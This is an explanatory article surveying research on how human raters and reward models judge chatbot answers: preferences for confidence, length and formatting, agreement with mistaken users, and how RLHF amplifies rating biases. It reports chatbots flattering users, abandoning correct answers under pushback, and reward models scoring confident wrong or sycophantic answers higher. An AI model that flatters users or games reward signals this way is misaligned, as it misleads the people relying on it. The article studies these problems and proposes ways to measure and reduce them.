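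Participants relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, as in "I'm certain it's...". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", about as often as on expressions of certainty, so an answer only has to leave out any sign of doubt to be believed.

These participants were deciding what to believe rather than which answer was better. To study preferences between answers, Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets that developers had used to train a public reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, so a hedged answer won about 47% of the time.

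Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common among rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than either hedged or emphatic ones. So in these datasets, raters slightly disfavored hedging and did not favor answers that added phrases like "I'm certain".

This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' results, because their crowdworkers judged the tone of whole answers, and a plain answer with no hedges can sound assertive. The penalty in the datasets is small, and its cause is unclear. Models may hedge more when they know less, so raters could have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong or unhelpful, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare answers of equal accuracy. One of the four datasets was also synthetic, so it isn't direct evidence of what people prefer.

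Even a small penalty for expressing doubt matters in cases like the question about Sweden, where only the correct answer advised the reader to check. A rater who doesn't know the date might reasonably take that doubt as a reason to prefer the answer with the wrong year.

### Length and formatting

The largest body of evidence on length comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give a score to each model rather than to each answer. In 2024, its developers suspected that some models owed part of their rank to long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their correction, called style control. In a simplified version that corrects only for length, the formula becomes:

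P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s(A) - s(B) + γz)))

Here s is a model's strength, z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The regression estimates γ and all the strengths together from the votes. If a model tends to win only when its answers are longer, γz accounts for those wins and the model's estimated s is lower.

The developers based z on the difference in length divided by the combined length, so the same difference counts for more between short answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. The developers then normalised these values to make different features comparable. They treated headings, bold text and lists the same way.

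Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. Lists came next at 0.031, followed by headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If the normalisation sets one standard deviation to 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When the developers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

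When many models have similar scores, a few percentage points per vote can move a model many places in the ranking. Before style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the smaller versions of two leading models, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell to 11th and Grok-2-mini to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. On a subset of harder prompts, style control moved GPT-4o-mini from fourth to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first.

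These changes don't show that voters were wrong about GPT-4o-mini. LMSYS warn that the analysis is observational and that length may go along with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question sets out its steps. The regression would then attribute part of the explanation's benefit to length and underrate models that explain well. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which could settle this by varying the length of otherwise similar answers.

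Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), extended the method to emotional tone. They had a language model classify the tone of chatbot replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and counted emojis. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative replies, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

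The raw percentages overstate the effect of tone, since cheerful models may also be better or write more. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the other features, the coefficient was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and -0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Tone still contributed to some changes in rank. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

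Emojis had almost no effect in that analysis, but *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and many reward models all favour emojis, lists, links and bold text. Links are a particular concern because they look like evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2026) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and found that the number of citations influenced people's preferences even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. A citation can help a rater catch an error only if the rater opens it.

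Such sites now control for style, though not in every ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has ranked search chatbots without style control by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently in search.

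In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases, which it had found in votes from users who were partway through a conversation with one model when the site offered them a comparison. These users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Neither preference is related to accuracy, and LMSYS's original style control would not have corrected for either.

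Correcting for style doesn't measure whether answers are true. In July 2026, Arena launched an opt-in ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the score as a weighted combination of human preference and the correctness of an answer's claims, judged against credible online sources.

The change moved most of OpenAI's models up, while Anthropic's fell or stayed in place. Arena concludes that people generally prefer Anthropic's models but that OpenAI's newest ones are generally more factual. These results show that preference and accuracy still diverge among current models, but not how much of the gap is due to style.

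### When style is a fair guide

A rater who can't check an answer has some reason to go by its tone. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions and, in most of the prompts, asked them to express how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed doubt 32%, where guessing would give 25%. A rater choosing between a certain and a doubtful answer would have done better to pick the certain one, but would still have been wrong to trust it, since nearly half of such answers were incorrect.

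In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, tone was not a guide to accuracy, probably because a hidden instruction set the tone regardless of whether the model could answer correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the models' tone was not fixed in advance, so it could reflect their ability to answer. Confidence is useful evidence only to the extent that it depends on that ability. If developers train a model to sound confident because raters like it, the training, like the hidden instruction, sets the tone regardless of whether the model can answer correctly.

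People can use expressions of confidence well when the expressions are reliable and people learn whether the answers were right. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of the capital-city game, with feedback after each. Participants won a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the chatbot sounded certain only if it was right, they made the correct decision 97% of the time.

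Another group saw five confident but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and relied on them 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy again, but this group still made the correct decision only 86% of the time. A group that had seen five hesitant but correct answers recovered almost completely, to 98%. The researchers had excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

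Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that people consider confident witnesses more credible, but that an error hurts a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. Preference raters seldom learn whether the answer they chose was right, so a confidently wrong model doesn't lose their trust as such a witness would. The next rater may also never have seen the model's earlier mistakes.

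Length is a fair signal when the extra text contains something the user needs, such as a missing step or an important exception. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem, so they weren't simply rewarding word count. But each additional claim is another chance of error. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and one with 40 claims has only a 45% chance. The longer answer may still be more useful, but a rater who doesn't check either answer will miss the errors that came with the added detail.

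Correcting for one of these biases can make another worse. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a model for long answers during training, its answers became shorter but more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions (*Reward Bias Substitution*).

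## Whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user

The user who asked about Sweden didn't indicate what she believed. If she had added that she thought the year was 1963, answer B would have agreed with her and answer A would have contradicted her, which might have given the rater another reason to choose B. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user it should correct.

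Chatbots trained on ratings have often tended to agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots commented more favourably on an argument when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure of its answer. Ratings are a plausible cause, since Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models rarely drop an answer when a user objects until developers train them beyond the initial stage. But that later training includes examples to imitate as well as ratings, so it helps to look at which answers raters chose.

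### How well agreement predicts a choice

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 random pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the beliefs the user had stated. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, -1 if B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

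P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ... + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is the value of a feature and each α is its weight. The formula uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference between two scores. The starting assumption in the fitting was that every weight was probably close to zero, so a feature needed clear support in the data to get a large weight.

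The formula, which used 23 features, correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had left out when fitting it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. All else equal, an answer with the most influential feature would win about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken user benefits from being truthful but is penalised for disagreeing.

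The main weakness is that the truthfulness labels came from GPT-4, which was given only the conversation and the two answers. When a user is right, the answer that matches their beliefs is usually also the more accurate one. If GPT-4's labels missed that difference in accuracy, the regression could have attributed raters' preference for accuracy to a preference for agreement. The regression also pools users who were right with users who were wrong, and only the second group shows whether raters reward sycophancy.

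### Convincing answers to mistaken users

In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the user was always wrong. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the belief that a moving object will eventually stop unless a force acts on it. For each misconception, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained the error. The crowdworkers could not use the internet or check facts in other ways.

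The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers also scored the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, and above a correction without one for 95% of the whole set. These results suggest that some of the apparent preference for agreement comes from lower scores for curt answers, since a bare correction isn't much help even when it's right.

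The comparison also favored the sycophantic answers. The researchers drew 4,096 candidates for each one and kept the candidate that a reward model scored highest, but they didn't select the corrections this way. The experiment therefore shows how raters might fare against a capable model that had learned to please them, rather than how often they reward sycophancy from an ordinary chatbot.

The difficulty levels are also based on Claude 2, and people may find different misconceptions hard. Some of the harder items are debatable, such as the claim that the keto diet is just a new version of the Atkins diet. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the statements may be true and call the dataset a proof of concept.

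### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, sorted ordinary preference data by whether the user deserved agreement. They sampled HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept the 41,783 records in which the user made at least one claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable or one of three other types. It then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from 0 (strongly challenging the claim) to 6 (explicitly validating it).

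The researchers summarised the results as a margin, which is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. For HH-RLHF, the margin is 10.6 points (35.5 minus 24.9).

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
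| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie, where both answers agreed with the user equally. Ties keep the margin small because raters have no more agreeable answer to favour. Without the ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The margins for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore differ because Chatbot Arena had more ties. The 59% is not far from the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' largest effect implies, though they held other features constant and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't.

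The results for each combination of claim type and subject type are more revealing. The table shows the margins for some of these combinations.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

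Raters favored agreement less when the user was wrong, which suggests that they don't simply like agreement. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreeing answers was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and in Community Alignment the margin for invalid moral claims was slightly negative. Community Alignment's raters also leaned against answers that endorsed users' unsupported beliefs about themselves, by 7.7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter people.

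But when the user is wrong, raters who reliably rewarded correction would produce a strongly negative margin, so a margin near zero is not a good result. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters were about as likely to choose the more validating answer to an invalid moral claim as the more challenging one. In Chatbot Arena, they clearly favoured the more validating answer.

Raters weren't consistently more careful with high-stakes claims either. The margin was smaller for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in HH-RLHF (2.9 points versus 12.5), but larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8).

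The results for individual slices are less certain than the totals. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons. In a slice near that minimum, if about half the pairs were ties, chance alone could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction. The +23.4 would still be above zero, but its size would be very uncertain, and the +3.4 and -2.3 would be impossible to tell apart.

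### What the grader can establish

All these margins depend on a language model's judgments of the conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared its judgments with those of people on 398 examples. It matched the majority of three authors on 92% of the first 299 and a panel of five experts on 93% of the other 99. Chosen answers were also more agreeable overall when two other language models did the grading.

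The experts gave yes-or-no labels, which are easier to match than positions on a seven-step scale. Random mistakes on that scale would mostly pull the margins towards zero, so the raters' real preference could be somewhat stronger than it appears. Consistent mistakes are more worrying because, for example, if the grader tended to read gentle corrections as partial agreement, raters who preferred gentleness would appear to prefer agreement.

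The grader's labels are also harder to verify when users make moral claims. A factual claim can be checked against sources, but people may reasonably disagree about whether someone was wrong to skip a family wedding. The grader could label a moral claim as contested or as a matter of values, which helps, but a label of "invalid" is still a language model's judgment. Some of the voters behind the +23.4 may have sided with the user because they disagreed with Gemini about right and wrong.

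Even perfect labels wouldn't show why raters chose as they did. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and the better model may also be the more agreeable one. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research on sycophancy for generally not measuring how people perceive the answers. A rater may not notice that an answer flatters the user, or may notice but mind it less than the grader does.

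Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) note in *From Constitutions to Control* that a single answer agreeing with the user is hard to judge, because the model might have given the same answer if the user had given no opinion. They therefore remove the user's opinion from the prompt, generate new answers and check whether the substance changes.

Researchers could test raters the same way, by showing everyone the same two answers about Sweden but varying the question. In one version the user believes it was 1963, in another the user believes it was 1967, and in a third the user offers no opinion. If B did better when the user believed it was 1963, its accuracy, length and tone couldn't explain the change, because they would be identical in every version.

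### Reassurance and advice

People often ask chatbots for advice on matters that have no factual answer. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models respond by validating the user's feelings, being indirect instead of giving clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing of a problem without question. They used GPT-4o to detect these behaviors in the chosen and rejected answers of four preference datasets. Three of the datasets supplied 1,445 requests for advice, and HH-RLHF supplied 10,000 random pairs.

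In the requests for advice, 38% of chosen answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% of chosen answers were indirect, compared with 54% of rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, 5% of chosen answers and 4% of rejected ones validated the user's feelings, while 47% of chosen answers and 41% of rejected ones were indirect. These differences are statistically significant but small, and not all of them reflect human preferences, because one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains choices made by GPT-4.

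Neither set showed a significant difference in how often answers accepted the user's framing. This habit is the most relevant to factual errors, because an answer that accepts a false premise leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. So the raters seem to have rewarded a considerate manner more than a failure to correct mistakes.

The preference for indirectness is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters slightly disfavoured expressions of doubt, because the two studies counted different things. An adviser who suggests that the user talk to a colleague, instead of telling them to, is being indirect without expressing doubt about any fact.

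The raters in these datasets were often judging replies to somebody else's problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to advice addressed to them. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

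In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. After discussing their own conflicts with the sycophantic chatbot, participants considered themselves about 25% more in the right than those who used the non-sycophantic one, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on either measure, so friendliness doesn't explain why the affirmation persuaded people.

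This is the clearest evidence that people like being told they are right, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. But it is only indirect evidence about preference data, because each participant saw only one kind of reply, while a preference rater sees two side by side. Seeing a reply that challenges them next to one that flatters them might make raters recognise the flattery more easily, or welcome it more.

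### Why a rater might choose agreement

A rater may choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken user because she shares the mistake, because she can't tell which answer is right, or because she knows the user is wrong but finds agreement kinder. The recorded preference is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

Raters are likely to share a user's mistake when the misconception is widespread, because both come from the public that holds it. A rater who believes that a moving object stops by itself chooses the answer that says so because she thinks it is correct, not to please anyone. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences, but this helps only when most people would choose correctly. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong answer, a majority of five raters will choose it 16% of the time. If a common misconception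 raises that chance to 60%, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment can't show whether raters made mistakes because they shared the misconceptions or because they were unsure. Their crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions, which would happen either if more of them held those beliefs or if they found the arguments harder to judge. Asking the crowdworkers beforehand whether they thought each statement was true would have helped to distinguish the two.

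A preference for kindness better explains other findings. In Cheng and colleagues' datasets, the answers raters chose were more validating and less direct than the ones they rejected, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validation when users gave little sign of being open to disagreement. Raters may have felt that contradicting such a user would be rude or pointless.

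Giving raters the correct answer before they choose would separate kindness from the other two causes. Raters who had shared the mistake or been unsure should then mostly switch to the correction, provided they trusted the information. Those who still preferred agreement would have some other reason, such as kindness. Better fact-checking wouldn't change their choices, but better corrections might. *ELEPHANT* proposes that preference datasets include answers that don't flatter the user but are still polite, truthful and well written, so that raters don't have to choose between honesty and good manners.

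### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues proved that a certain bias among raters shifts the reward towards agreement. Such a bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because she holds the belief in question and is the one being corrected. Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies to someone else's misconception, which they expected would make the choices more reliable.

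Existing datasets hint that being the user matters most when an answer judges the user's conduct. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only acted as users. The two groups had almost the same margin on valid factual claims, but on invalid moral or interpersonal claims the margin was 23.4 points for the real users and 3.4 for the crowdworkers. However, the datasets also differ in their models, questions and raters, and the subsets may be small.

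An experiment could test this idea properly. Researchers would ask people which common misconceptions on a list they believed, then have each person write a question that mentioned one they believed. They would prepare two equally long and polite answers to each question, one that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it. They would then randomly assign each participant to rate the answers to their own question or to a question by someone else with the same misconception. Since both groups would share the mistake, any stronger preference for agreement among people rating answers to their own questions would come from having written the question.

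A third group, who knew the claim was false, could rate the same pairs. If they chose the correction far more often than strangers who held the misconception, shared mistakes would probably be an important cause, although the groups might differ in other ways, such as education. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with questions about the participants' own behaviour, where the gap between writers and strangers might be larger.

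A company that collects votes from its users could run a simpler test by showing a sample of their conversations, with permission, to independent raters. If the users chose answers that agreed with them more often than the independent raters did, that would suggest that writing the prompt strengthens the bias. It wouldn't prove it, because users know things about their situation that they didn't put in the prompt, and some answers that look like flattery to a stranger may be right.

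## How rating errors enter the reward model

Training fits a reward model to every vote with the same formula, so mistaken votes affect its scores just as correct ones do. The damage depends partly on how many votes are wrong, but more on whether the wrong votes favour the same kind of answer.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, but they click the wrong button on one vote in five, whichever answer they meant to choose. A then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the votes. In general, if A's true share is p and a fraction ε of the votes flip at random, A's recorded share is

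1/2 + (1 - 2ε)(p - 1/2)

Random flips pull response A's share of the votes towards one half, but they can't push it past one half unless more than half of the votes flip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. In this example, the flips reduce A's share from 80% to 68%, so the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher score.

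*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping labels in preference datasets made reward models less confident but barely changed how often they scored the better answer higher. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated votes differed from what raters without any randomness would have chosen. The trend predicted by the theory still appeared, though less clearly, and the researchers suspect that noisy votes just require more data.

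More data doesn't help with systematic errors, which favour one kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this is true even if raters make the errors independently.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Raters compare a correct, plainly worded answer with a wrong, confident one. A rater who spots the error chooses the correct answer. A rater who misses it goes by tone and chooses the wrong answer 80% of the time. If a share d of raters spot the error, then

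P(correct answer wins) = d + 0.2 × (1 - d)

If 60% of raters spot the error, the correct answer wins 68% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.75 higher than the wrong answer. If only 30% spot it, the correct answer wins 44% and scores 0.24 lower than the wrong answer, even though no rater knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

The first result is the same 68% that random clicks produced above, so the votes alone are not enough to tell whether raters were careless or some of them were swayed by the confident tone.

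The two answers tie when d is 37.5%. If raters who miss the error choose the wrong answer with probability q, the break-even detection rate is

1 - 1/(2q)

When q is 1, half of the raters have to spot the error for the correct answer to tie. When q is 0.5, tone makes no difference, and the correct answer comes out ahead if any raters spot the error.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught at most about one in eleven of the factual errors in assertive answers. At that rate, by the same formula, a wrong answer wins most votes if the raters who miss the error choose it more than 55% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they can't be combined into an estimate for any real dataset. But if raters miss most errors,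 a slight preference for style is enough to make the wrong answer score higher than the correct one.

This simplifies how real raters behave. Some spot an error and still prefer the answer that contains it, which raises the break-even rate. Others vaguely doubt an answer without finding the error, which lowers the rate.

Some errors are also harder to catch than others. Suppose raters catch 60% of errors on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. If they choose the correct answer whenever they catch the error, and the confident wrong answer 80% of the time when they miss it, correct answers win 68% of comparisons on the easier half, 44% on the harder half and 56% overall. A crude reward model that learned only the overall average would favour correct answers everywhere. A better one that recognised the harder questions could learn to favour confident wrong answers on them, so improving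 the reward model could make it reproduce the raters' mistakes more closely.

### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when developers train a language model on such scores. They studied questions in which the user holds a false belief, so that an answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. They call a comparison between one answer of each kind a mixed pair, and they summarise the raters' bias on a question as

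B = average over mixed pairs of log(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model gives it. The same calculation applies to confident wrong answers and correct ones. In the worked example with 30% detection, B is 0.24.

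Because B averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only one comparison in 10,000. Agreeing answers then win 63% of these comparisons overall, but B is about -0.16 because the clumsy answer's log-odds are so negative that they outweigh the other nine.

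RLHF reweights each answer by exp(β × reward), where β is the optimisation pressure. (Some papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to the starting model, so a larger β means less pressure.) Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers are confident and wrong, the rest are correct, and the wrong ones score 0.24 higher. The odds of a wrong answer start at one to four. With β at 1, training multiplies those odds by 56/44, the ratio of votes for wrong answers to votes for correct ones, and the share of wrong answers rises to 24%. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds by (56/44)^10, or about 11, and the share rises to 74%.

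The same process removes errors when the correct answer scores higher. If 60% of raters had spotted the error, a β of 10 would leave about one wrong answer in 7,500.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Then

change in the share of wrong answers = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if wrong answers tend to carry larger weights exp(βr) than correct ones, and only then does training make wrong answers more common. If a share p of the starting answers are wrong, the formula becomes

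p(1 - p)(m₁ - m₀) / average of exp(βr)

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among wrong answers and m₀ the average among correct ones. In the example with β at 1, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.273 / 1.055, or about 0.04, which is the rise from 20% to 24%.

If the starting model never gives the wrong answer, the factor p(1 - p) is zero and training has nothing to amplify. This gives some protection on questions the model already answers reliably, but strong pressure can overcome it. With β at 10, wrong answers would grow from 1% of the starting model's output to about 10% after training.

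Under weak pressure, whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls depends only on whether wrong or correct answers have the higher average score. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter most, and the direction can reverse. Suppose every wrong answer scores 1, while 95% of correct answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3 because they are very well written. If 20% of answers are wrong at the start, that share rises to 26% when the pressure β is 1 but falls to 8% when β is 2, because the correct answers that score 3 then make up most of the output. A few unusually persuasive wrong answers could have the opposite effect.

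Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but it depends on an answer's rank among the starting model's answers rather than on how much higher it scores. If 20% of answers are wrong and they always score even slightly higher than the correct ones, best-of-16 returns a wrong answer 97% of the time.

The best-of-N theorem describes the selection exactly, but the training results assume unlimited votes, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the probabilities in the formula. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops before reaching those probabilities, so the 74% illustrates a tendency and is not a prediction.

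B also matches the score gap less closely when the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters poorly. If the raters' and the fitted model's win probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a gap of at least B minus 11 times the average error in the fitted probabilities. When B is 0.24 and the average error is just over two percentage points, the theorem no longer guarantees any gap, though there might still be one.

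### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with mistaken users. They took questions with known answers and added a user's false belief to each. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct them. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

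Agreeing answers scored higher on average than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so the reward models hadn't learned to always score agreement higher. The three models gave similar results, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The instructions for the supportive answers prohibited any admission that the user might be wrong, which probably also made those answers sound surer and more encouraging. Some of the 30 to 40% may therefore reflect a preference for tone. The researchers also didn't control for length.

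The researchers then used best-of-N to check whether the scores predicted behaviour. Drawing more answers made the selected one more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the other questions. Some connection was expected, because the same reward model produced the scores and selected the answers. The test is still informative because the answers written under special instructions came from one language model and the ordinary answers in the best-of-N test came from another.

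In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in four reward models that rank at or near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on a model called DeBERTa. To test whether a reward model favours answers that agree with the user, they kept only questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest. A reward model whose highest-scored answer never changed would score 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second.

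| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

AllenAI's model shows the clearest preference for agreement, since it nearly always preferred users' answers when they were right and usually preferred them when they were wrong. DeBERTa's results look more like unreliable scoring. Even a correct suggestion made it switch away from the correct answer 40% of the time, which a preference for agreement can't explain.

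Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This is much like the question about Sweden, where the correct answer is tentative and the wrong one isn't. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models tended to score the unhedged one higher, although the hedged one would do the user less harm.

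In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence rating to two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence rating, whether the answer was good or bad. The implied rewards of a model trained by direct preference optimisation showed the same bias.

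This is stronger evidence of a preference for stated confidence than anything in the human studies, because the two copies are otherwise identical. It doesn't show that raters share that preference. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally don't contain such confidence ratings, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps from confident wording in the answers that raters chose. In the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, hedged answers still won about 47% of the time. A reward model may turn a mild preference among raters into a more rigid rule, but the audits didn't compare reward models with the raters whose choices trained them. Developers also train some reward models partly on the choices of other language models.

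### Why bad labels go unnoticed

Companies could ask raters to justify their choices, as NVIDIA did, in the hope of exposing mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of what they chose. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better.

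The participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

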